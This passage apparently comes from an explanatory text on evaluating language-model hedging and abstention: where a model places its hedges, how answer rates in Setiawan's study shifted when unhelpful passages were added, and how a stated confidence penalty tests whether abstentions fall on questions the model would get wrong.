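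Changing which fact is missing is also useful. If the note names Walter Finch but omits the opening year, the hedge should move from the architect to the year. A model that writes "The library opened in 1907, and it was probably designed by Walter Finch" has put its hedge where the training examples usually had one. Coding each claim separately would reveal this.

Setiawan's four versions come close to this design, because the questions stay the same while the passages change. Under the second prompt, the models answered 79.3% of questions with supportive passages and 79.0% when unhelpful passages replaced two of the five. When the evidence was removed, they abstained on nearly every question. On average, then, abstention depended on whether the evidence was present, and adding unhelpful passages made little difference. Individual answers were less stable. The models abstained on 8.7% of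 the questions they had answered correctly before the unhelpful passages were added. They must also have answered some questions on which they had previously abstained, because the total barely changed.

Stating a penalty also lets evaluators check whether a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. At 0.9, more than 90% of its answers should be right. If it abstains more but its remaining answers are no more accurate, it is withholding answers almost at random.
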